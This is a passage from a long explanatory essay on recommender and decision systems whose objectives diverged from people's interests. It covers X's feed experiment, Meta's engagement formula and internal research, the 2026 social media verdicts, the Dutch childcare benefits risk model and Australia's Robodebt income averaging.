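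In August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely accepted the diagnosis, writing that the company had known that angry replies caused people to see more of the same content. In July, X had therefore increased the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts, which Bier said had reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the change adds 15 to the reply weight when the user and the author follow each other. If the cycling group also followed our user, post A would now score 0.5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.30 and overtake the insult at 0.23. All the measurements above predate this change, so the current feed may be better than the one they describe. X made the change more than three years after Twitter first published a formula with a high weight on replies.

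### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

A feed that makes the evening slightly worse for each of millions of users does harm that adds up, even if it has no lasting effect on any of them. Finding out whether it also changes them, and whether that change then affects what they see, takes a longer experiment. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran one in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

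The polling company YouGov recruited active American users, 76% of whom used the algorithmic feed at the start and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Both surveys were completed by 4,965 people, and about 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

This design amounts to two experiments. The first, among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, compares those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. The second, among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, compares those who switched it off with those who kept it on. The table shows the effect of switching in standard deviations.

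| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All attitudes on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
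| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and towards the other one.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a bell curve to about the 55th percentile. On individual questions, about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched the algorithm on. About 33% of the first group and 41% of the second had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

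The researchers also collected the first 100 posts in both feeds from several hundred participants. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 15% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts was about one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. The largest difference was in posts from news organizations, which made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic feed. Posts from political activists made up 22% of the chronological feed and 27% of the algorithmic feed.

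We can't tell from this how much of the conservative tilt came from ranking by engagement and how much from the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk. Gauthier and colleagues note that the results depend on the platform and the period. They also cite earlier work that found a tilt to the right when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, years before Musk bought the company, so his preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

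### Why switching off did not undo the change

Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 12% of the people who switched the algorithm on ended up following at least one of the conservative accounts in the study, compared with 8% of those who did not. The increase was clearest for the accounts of conservative activists. The researchers estimate that if the people who switched had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This estimate comes from a small group, but it shows how a ranking's effects could continue after the ranking is removed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, and so kept seeing their posts.

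This is a feedback loop. When a post by an unfamiliar activist leads a user to follow that activist, it changes which posts both feeds can draw on afterwards. This loop also complicates the comparison that Milli and colleagues and many other researchers rely on. If the algorithm has already influenced whom a person follows, the chronological feed doesn't show what the person would have chosen without it.

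It is less certain that the effect lasts than that it exists. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had stayed with the default algorithmic feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control, could partly explain it.

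### The 2020 election experiments

Before this study, the best-known evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists a companion experiment in which Facebook users saw less content from like-minded sources, again with no measurable change in attitudes.

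The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for people who already had it, and when Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, they found no effect either. The Meta experiment could not have detected an effect that began when people first used the algorithm and persisted after it was switched off. Neither study found a change in polarization. The attitudes that did change on X concerned a current war and current prosecutions, and people may change their minds about these more easily than they change parties. The platforms also differ, and nobody has yet shown that switching the algorithm on would have the same effect on Facebook as on X.

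Experiments in which people left a platform fit this explanation. A study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. People who leave no longer see posts from any of the accounts they follow, including those the algorithm introduced them to, while people who only switch off the ranking still see them.

All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else, including those who write the posts, carries on as before. If politicians and publishers write angrier posts because the algorithm ranks them higher, people in both groups see those posts, so comparing the groups misses the effect. Milli and colleagues raise this point about the Meta study, and it applies equally to their own study and the experiment on X. Meta's internal research offers some evidence on how publishers respond.

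### Re-ranking hostile posts, and the audits of YouTube

Switching on X's algorithm brings people more posts from activists but also more entertainment, and the two might pull their feelings about the other party in opposite directions. In a more selective experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and hostility between parties up or down in people's X feeds. Gauthier and colleagues report that this influenced affective polarization. So the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, even though seven weeks of X's algorithm as a whole did not measurably do so.

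The result also suggests that a platform could reduce hostility without giving up ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested alternative algorithms on X, Facebook and Reddit, and reports that they reduced polarization without reducing engagement. One of them replaced the most political fifth of a person's feed with posts chosen largely because they challenged political stereotypes. If this holds up when a company applies it to all its users, fixing the mismatch would cost the company little, and the mismatch would persist more because of a lack of interest than because fixing it conflicts with profit.

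A stronger claim about feedback is that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. A 2020 audit traced such paths through recommended channels. But Milli and colleagues report that in later studies of what people watched, viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other websites, which suggests that they had gone looking for those channels. Other studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a person sees only views they agree with.

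These findings are evidence against the idea that a recommender routinely turns moderate people into extremists, but weaker evidence that it has no influence. A link from another website does not involve YouTube's recommendations, but someone may have subscribed to a channel because YouTube once recommended it, just as someone may follow an activist on X because the feed recommended them. Researchers would have to record how each subscription began to know which ones came from recommendations.

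### How strong is the loop?

The experiment on X shows one pass through a feedback loop, in which the ranking changes which accounts users follow and those follows change what appears in their feeds. Whether the original tilt levels off or keeps growing depends on how much of it each pass feeds back, which the experiment does not show. Finding out would require measuring the same users' feeds and opinions repeatedly over months or years, but Gauthier and colleagues surveyed opinions only at the end of the seven weeks.

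All 3,759 people in the study's larger group already used the algorithmic feed. Half kept it for seven more weeks and half switched it off, and at the end the two halves' opinions were no different. If the algorithm had still been pushing its regular users in one direction at a steady rate, those who kept it should have moved further. The lack of a difference is consistent with a feedback loop that has most of its effect early and then levels off. It doesn't prove this, since the people who switched off might have kept drifting at the same pace because of the accounts they followed.

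Even a permanent shift in opinion would not by itself make a country less resilient. If voters care somewhat more about immigration and somewhat less about Ukraine, the country can still hold elections, people can still expose false claims, and voters can still change their minds. Newspapers, churches and trade unions have always moved people's opinions. There are good reasons to object when a company's ranking formula moves them without users' knowledge, but those reasons concern fairness and consent, and would apply equally to a shift to the left.

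The fall in news is closer to what Kasirzadeh and Christiano fear. If more people get their information from activists and fewer see professional reporting, a society could become slower to agree that something has gone wrong. But the experiment measured which posts appeared in the feed, not what people knew. Switching the algorithm on did not lead people to follow fewer news outlets, and they may have kept reading the news elsewhere. To detect a loss of resilience, researchers would have to compare how people with different feeds respond to a real shock, such as a disputed election result or a false report of an attack, and how quickly they correct their mistakes.

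## Facebook and Instagram: what Meta measured and what it changed

The experiments on X compared users with other users, so they could not show how the people who write posts respond to a ranking. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021, studied that question itself. It had user surveys, A/B tests and a team of data scientists whose job was to find problems, so few companies were better placed to notice a mismatch. The public knows what Meta found mainly because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied and disclosed internal documents in 2021. Lawsuits have since revealed more. In both cases, critics of the company chose which documents to emphasize, so the public record may leave out some of what Meta did right.

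### A formula for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked its News Feed, where users spent most of their time on the site. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced that it would prioritize posts that started conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive from internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

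The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions" and gave each kind of interaction a number of points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as "love" or "angry"), or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment of about five words counted as substantial. Facebook then adjusted the total for how well the people knew each other, for example multiplying it by 0.3 if they were strangers.

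Staff worked out these values in just over a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used earlier experiments to estimate which kinds led people to post more. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noticed that the documents don't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments. Facebook told Metz that it had tested three versions on some users before the launch. It also said the change was less radical than it sounded because the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account.

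Suppose a photograph of a new baby gets 40 likes and two substantial comments, for a score of 100 points. An article about abortion gets five likes, eight "angry" reactions and ten substantial comments from people arguing, for a score of 345. If the people arguing were all strangers to one another, the adjustment would reduce this to about 104, but it would not reduce the score for an argument among friends.

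### What the staff found

The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant ones. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. These surveys came closer to measuring what users wanted than any count of comments did, and Facebook had the results within months of the launch.

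That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the formula rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about white people had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled to find readers. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had reasons of his own to dislike the formula. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

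Political parties made similar complaints. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that 80% of its posts were now negative, up from half before the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to ones that did better on Facebook.

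Facebook's ranking created feedback by influencing the people who write the posts. It changed what political parties said and, if those parties were right, what they stood for, whereas the ranking on X changed which existing accounts people followed. A change in a party's positions also affects voters who have never opened Facebook.

However, most of this evidence comes from interested parties describing their own behavior. Nobody compared the Polish party with a similar one that the change had not affected, and a party that has become more hostile may have a motive to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in the proportion of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics, but that rise covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, when people would probably have become angrier under any formula. A Facebook spokesman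 replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*. One employee had warned earlier that favouring controversial posts might let in more abuse and clickbait. A 2019 report from outside the company, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

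### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Staff proposed several repairs, and Facebook adopted some of them.

| Problem or proposal | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| The formula was reducing daily use of the Android app in India (April 2018) | Used a different balance, with more video, in 11 countries by the end of September 2018 |
| Stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares | Reduced the boost for civic and health posts in spring 2020 |
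| Extend that change to other posts | Zuckerberg declined in April 2020 to do so if it noticeably reduced interactions |
| Give less weight to "angry" reactions | Cut them from 5 points to 1.5, then planned a cut to zero for October 2020 |
| Rely less on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Began expanding tests of this in August 2021 |

Facebook took about six months to adapt the formula where it was causing the company to lose users. It took longer to reduce the boost for long chains of reshares. A data scientist proposed limiting such reshares in April 2019, and Facebook first reduced the boost a year later, for civic and health posts. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team that proposed extending the reduction to other posts, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with the interaction measure.

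The "angry" reaction was easier to deal with, because setting its value to zero had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short summary of The Washington Post's reporting. The company had apparently been rewarding anger for years without increasing engagement. In the example above, though, removing the angry reactions lowers the abortion article's score only from 345 to 305, because most of its points come from the argument in the comments.

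Facebook's executives gave a more favourable account. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimization, and that the company employs a team to find and reduce such problems. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of attributing false motives to Facebook's leaders. The fixes in the table partly support Backstrom, since the company did not simply ignore its researchers, but it often chose engagement over their advice when the two conflicted.

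### Instagram and its young users

Haugen's documents also covered Instagram's research on teenagers. In a 2019 presentation, staff wrote that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure referred only to girls who already had such problems. It added that the research covered 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, and that on 11 of them, struggling girls were more likely to say Instagram made things better than worse.

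Both sides were relying on teenagers' own opinions about what had caused their feelings. A girl can say she feels bad about her body, but it is much harder for her to know how she would have felt without Instagram. An experiment can answer that question better, and Meta had begun one. According to court filings that became public in November 2025, its researchers found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the project because, it says, the method was flawed.

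Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that documents from the first trial in 2026 also show that Meta allowed "beauty" filters, which alter a user's face, although employees and 18 experts had raised concerns that they could be harmful. This is evidence that Meta knew about a possible harm, but it doesn't show how much harm the filters did.

### The 2026 verdicts and what followed

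The plaintiff in that trial, a 20-year-old Californian whom the court called Kaley or KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had contributed to her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Meta blamed her difficult childhood. YouTube produced account records showing that she used the site only briefly each day, and her lawyer replied that she often watched without logging in.

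In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms, had known the design was dangerous and had failed to warn users. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the award was $3 million in damages plus $3 million in punitive damages. In early June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube followed on 13 July. Both still had to submit their arguments, and such appeals can take a long time.

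A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young people. In August a judge in the same case ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, or a harm to the whole community. He ordered it to pay another $567 million and to limit teenagers' use and notifications (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). But he found that federal law and constitutional free-speech protections prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm or to endless scrolling, according to *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (Source NM, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. In October another New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in a separate case about privacy and content moderation.

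The largest change to the products came from a settlement. In August Meta agreed to pay nearly all US states up to $17 billion over ten years, and later reports put the total at about $18 billion. Some of the terms are listed in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, will not see like counts on minors' posts, and can choose a feed not personalized by an algorithm. An independent auditor will have extensive access to the company's information. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. This condition reflects the fact that a company may lose users to its rivals if it fixes such a problem alone.

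Later test cases have not reached a verdict. One plaintiff dropped her remaining claims against Meta, and in late October and early November Meta and Snap settled with two teenagers whose trial was about to begin. The next test trials in Los Angeles are due to start in March 2027 (Novak Jones, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). The first school district chosen for trial has settled with all the companies, and a federal jury is due to hear another district's claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap in February. About 9,800 personal injury cases are pending (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*).

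The two sides in the federal case are also disputing which documents the public will see. In November, the plaintiffs asked the judge to penalize Meta for withholding documents as confidential legal advice. Infobae's *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal* (2026) reports that, according to the motion, Meta has rechecked thousands of these documents and concluded that it had wrongly withheld or blacked out about 93% of them. Meta calls the motion a litigation tactic and says the newly released documents are a small fraction of the more than 2.4 million it has handed over.

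### How much harm does social media do to adolescents?

Researchers disagree about how large the average effect is and whether it matters. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States, and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reanalysed the surveys in 2022, and objected that this result combined social media with television and girls with boys. When they looked only at girls' social media use, they found that each additional standard deviation of use was associated with mental health 0.11 to 0.24 standard deviations worse, or roughly 1% to 6% of the variation.

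Neither analysis can establish whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. In 2024, Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who doubts that social media is harmful, combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch replied that this average included very short breaks from social media, which may cause something like withdrawal, and that longer breaks showed clearer benefits.

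Studies that do find harm report effects of a similar size. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in the mid-2000s, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. In a very large experiment that academics ran with Meta in 2020, adults who left Facebook for six weeks felt 0.06 standard deviations better than those who left for one week, and for Instagram the difference was 0.04. One advantage of the college study is that whole groups of friends got Facebook at about the same time. When one person leaves and their friends stay, missing out may partly hide any benefit of leaving. None of these three results is about children, who may react differently.

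An effect of this size would be hard to notice in any one child, but it could matter across a population. Suppose social media worsens every teenager's distress by 0.1 standard deviations, and the most distressed 10% would have needed treatment without it. If distress follows a bell curve, the proportion needing treatment rises to about 12%. In a country with 20 million teenagers, around 370,000 more would need treatment, which is a serious harm made up of small effects on individuals.

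Meta responded to the verdicts by saying that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single ...". This is a good objection to the claim that Instagram caused the whole rise in teenage depression, but a weaker one to the claim that Instagram is one cause among several. Many illnesses have more than one cause, and doctors still try to reduce each cause.

### One plaintiff and a whole population

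The Los Angeles jury decided that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman, Kaley. That could be true even if the average effect on teenagers were zero. Kaley was also unlike a randomly chosen user, because she sued believing that the platforms had harmed her. Hers was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to go to trial. Whichever way the jury decided, its verdict could not have shown how many other users the platforms had harmed or whether they were safe.

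The jury's findings about the companies' conduct apply beyond Kaley's case. If Meta knew that its design was dangerous and failed to warn people, that is as relevant to other young users as to her, though an appeal court may still disagree with the jury. The settlements are weaker evidence, because Meta denied the states' allegations, and people close to Meta told AFP that it settled with the two teenagers for business reasons (*Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026).

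### Did Meta fail to notice, or fail to act?

Facebook's staff detected the mismatch in the 2018 formula within a year. They then found a plausible mechanism, proposed fixes and tested some of them. The company left part of the problem in place because fixing it might have reduced engagement, so this was mostly a case of managers choosing to tolerate a mismatch they knew about. But they did not foresee all of it. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

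The answer for Instagram is less clear. Meta had warnings that the app was bad for some teenage girls, but the size of the harm is still disputed outside the company, and there is no good evidence that Meta knew it. Meta had the users and tools to find out much more than it did. If the court filings describe the 2020 experiment correctly, the company stopped investigating after an unwelcome result, which is different from either missing a problem or measuring it and carrying on.

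In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person who notices that the system is damaging something it was not told to protect also changes its objective. At Facebook, the data scientists could see the damage, but to change the objective they needed approval from executives who were also responsible for keeping users engaged.

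## Automated benefit enforcement in the Netherlands and Australia

People can stop using Facebook if they dislike what it shows them, but a parent told to repay €30,000 can't opt out of dealing with the tax office, and may depend on it for next month's childcare money. In the 2010s the Dutch and Australian governments both sent very large numbers of people false or grossly excessive repayment demands. In the Netherlands, a machine-learning model selected some of the claims that officials checked, but the law and the officials turned small errors into large debts. In Australia, a fixed rule produced the debts directly, without machine learning.

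### How a missing receipt became a large Dutch debt

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs in advance, based on the parents' own estimates. Parents pay the rest and must be able to prove that they did. The tax office's benefits department, now a separate agency called Dienst Toeslagen, checks the claims and recovers overpayments.

The department read the law as requiring parents who could not prove all their childcare hours or their full contribution to repay the whole year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. This became known as the "all or nothing" approach, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), which the Dutch parliament requested from the Venice Commission, a European panel of constitutional lawyers.

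Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the allowance covers €10,000 of it. A parent who can prove paying only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000 is €200 short, but owes the state the full €10,000. The department could reclaim five years of allowances, so the same €200 gap every year would produce a debt of €50,000. Officials also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and could then refuse to let them repay in instalments. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019, and it later turned out to be unjustified in 94% of cases.

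In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a clause letting officials depart from the rules in cases of hardship. The government rejected the clause, replying that the department would be paying so many benefits that it had to run like a machine, and that exceptions would clog it, according to the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry. Parliament then passed the law without a general hardship clause.

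### What the risk-classification model did

From April 2013 to November 2019, the department ran a risk-classification model every month on new and changed claims for childcare and rent benefit. Staff had trained it on thousands of earlier claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, describes how the model worked. It gave each claim a score between 0 and 1 for its risk of containing an error. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. They did not know the score or the reason for the selection, and the model did not decide anyone's allowance.

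For childcare, the indicators included income, existing benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner, the number and ages of the children, the type of childcare and its distance from home. A small personal contribution often raised the score considerably, because officials had found more errors in such claims.

Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received a higher score. Staff had included it partly because of a fraud in which organizers brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits, and partly because they had seen more mistakes in claims from people without Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model also used how long ago an applicant's citizen service number was issued. People born in the Netherlands receive one at birth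 and immigrants usually receive one on arrival, so this could single out immigrants even without the nationality indicator.

If an official found a problem, the parent had to send in documents. When documents did not arrive, or the department failed to record them properly, the official could wrongly cut the allowance. The model selected roughly 93,000 claims, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of all selected claims.

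### How much of the harm came from the model?

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that racial profiling was part of the model's design and that, as a result, the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

Official figures suggest that the model played a smaller role. It selected the claims of more than 80,000 people, of whom the government had recognized about 5,500 as victims of the scandal, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The agency first published that count in January 2024, when 33,335 victims had been recognized in total (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The model had therefore selected about one in six recognized victims, and some of those may have got into trouble through other checks.

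Dienst Toeslagen also compared 600 childcare claims that the model had selected with 600 that officials had checked only because the allowance was large. It found no sign that officials treated the model's selections more harshly. The agency had chosen 100 claims in each group because the parents were recognized victims. Among the other 500 applicants in each group, 146 in the model's group and 145 in the comparison group were also victims. The agency was examining its own past conduct, though two outside professors validated the sample. It also did not examine whether the model had selected the right people.

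The number of checks depended on how many officials were available. Without the model, officials would probably have checked about as many claims and treated the parents the same way. So the model probably had more influence on who suffered than on how many did. That is still a serious problem, because the thousand highest-scoring childcare claims came disproportionately from people on low incomes, single parents and people without Dutch nationality. Parliament's 2020 inquiry blamed lawmakers, the tax office and the courts, but its remit excluded risk profiles, so it is weak evidence that the model was harmless.

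The tax office also discriminated in ways that did not come from the model. It subjected around 11,000 people to extra checks because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The model's nationality indicator gave everyone with a Dutch passport the same score, whether or not they had another one. In its best-known investigation, CAF 11, a special anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the parents using a childminding agency were dishonest and stopped allowances for whole groups of them, but found no fraud.

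Staff retrained the model on officials' verdicts about the claims it had selected, which created a feedback loop. This loop partly corrected the model's original error, whereas the one in the predictive policing example sustains it. Officials kept finding that claims from people without Dutch nationality were correct, so the nationality indicator counted for less each year, and the department removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Checks on randomly chosen claims may have helped, since they added claims to the training data that the model would not have selected. But retraining could not correct the department's definition of an error. If officials rejected claims over a missing signature, the model would learn to select similar claims.

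### Who warned the Dutch government

The department received warnings from outside and from its own staff. Most of the warnings below appear in the report of the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag or in the Venice Commission's opinion.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The government's lawyers advised the department to assess each family individually | It kept demanding full repayment |
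| 2013 | The deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator | The department kept it for five more years |
| August 2013 | A social affairs official warned that full repayment was a heavy punishment for unwitting parents | The policy continued |
| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote that stopping the allowances in the CAF 11 case was illegal and that parents deserved compensation | Managers discussed her memo but did not act, and parliament received the full text only in December 2020 |
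| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families in that case | The government treated it as an isolated problem and did not actively offer compensation |

Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax office appealed and the Council of State overruled those judgments. According to the Venice Commission, government ministers appear not to have known how large the problem was, because officials described the situation to them too favourably.

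Parents' lawyers, reporters, the Ombudsman and a few members of parliament kept pressing the issue. The broadcaster RTL brought the scandal to wide attention in 2018. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the tax office had to consider whether a demand was proportionate. The text of the law had not changed, so the judges could have ruled this way years earlier. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

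### Compensation, and the dispute over who deserved it

About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government has recognized over 43,000 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, according to the Dutch government notice *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*. The payments cover only part of the damage. According to Statistics Netherlands figures reported by NL Times, the authorities placed about 2,090 children of affected parents outside their homes, but the figures do not show how many of these placements resulted from the debts.

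In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the people compensated had not been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes the evidence, which came from seven people close to the process and from internal emails and memos. The redress agency took it as a sign of bias if the tax office had stopped an allowance without first writing to the parent. The agency assumed that no complete record of the letters existed, so it believed parents who said they had received none. There was a record, however, and government auditors found it reliable. At €30,000 each, 20,000 people wrongly recognized as victims would have received at least €600 million.

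Palmen, who wrote the memo that managers ignored in 2017, is now the state secretary in charge of redress. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), sent to parliament on 3 July, she called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the record shows only that the tax office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied, and that a parent may have suffered bias in other ways. She refused to reassess everyone because this would be impractical and cause great unrest, and said that nobody would have to return the money.

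A week later Palmen (2026) gave parliament figures that partly support NRC's doubts. Between 2007 and 2018 the department sent parents about 193,000 requests for information a year as part of its routine yearly check, and 87% of parents replied to the request or a reminder. She thought it unlikely that the department had lost replies from this check on a large scale. She also confirmed that before 2024 staff had questioned how generous the policy was, and that the agency had mostly reaffirmed the policy.

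Nobody can determine how many real victims there were without reopening the files, because the agency did not record why it found bias in each case. If NRC is right, there were at most about 23,000, and comparisons that use official recognition to measure harm are less reliable than they seem, including the one between claims the model selected and other claims.

### Robodebt and income averaging

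Australia's error was simpler. People on benefits there report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds figures for the whole year. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the welfare department ran a programme known as Robodebt, which compared the two by dividing a person's annual earnings evenly across the fortnights.

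Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in the fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefits) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
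| Benefit received | None | A$550 |
| Correct benefit | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due according to the averaged earnings | None | A$100 |

The annual total of A$26,000 is correct, and the person reported their earnings truthfully every fortnight. But averaging assigns earnings of A$1,000 to each of the 13 fortnights without work, so the person appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of those fortnights and is assigned a false debt of A$5,850.

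Average earnings were a proxy for actual fortnightly earnings. The proxy is exact for somebody with the same pay all year, but it fails for people who move in and out of work or whose hours vary, including many people who claim benefits. The mistake involved no training data or learned model, and a clerk with a calculator would have made it too, but far more slowly. Before the programme, staff often asked employers for payslips or other records when the figures did not match. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the calculation themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. The department went from starting about 20,000 reviews a year to starting about 20,000 a week.

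When a Federal Court judge approved the first class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected and cancel the remaining debts of about A$1 billion.

### Who warned the Australian government

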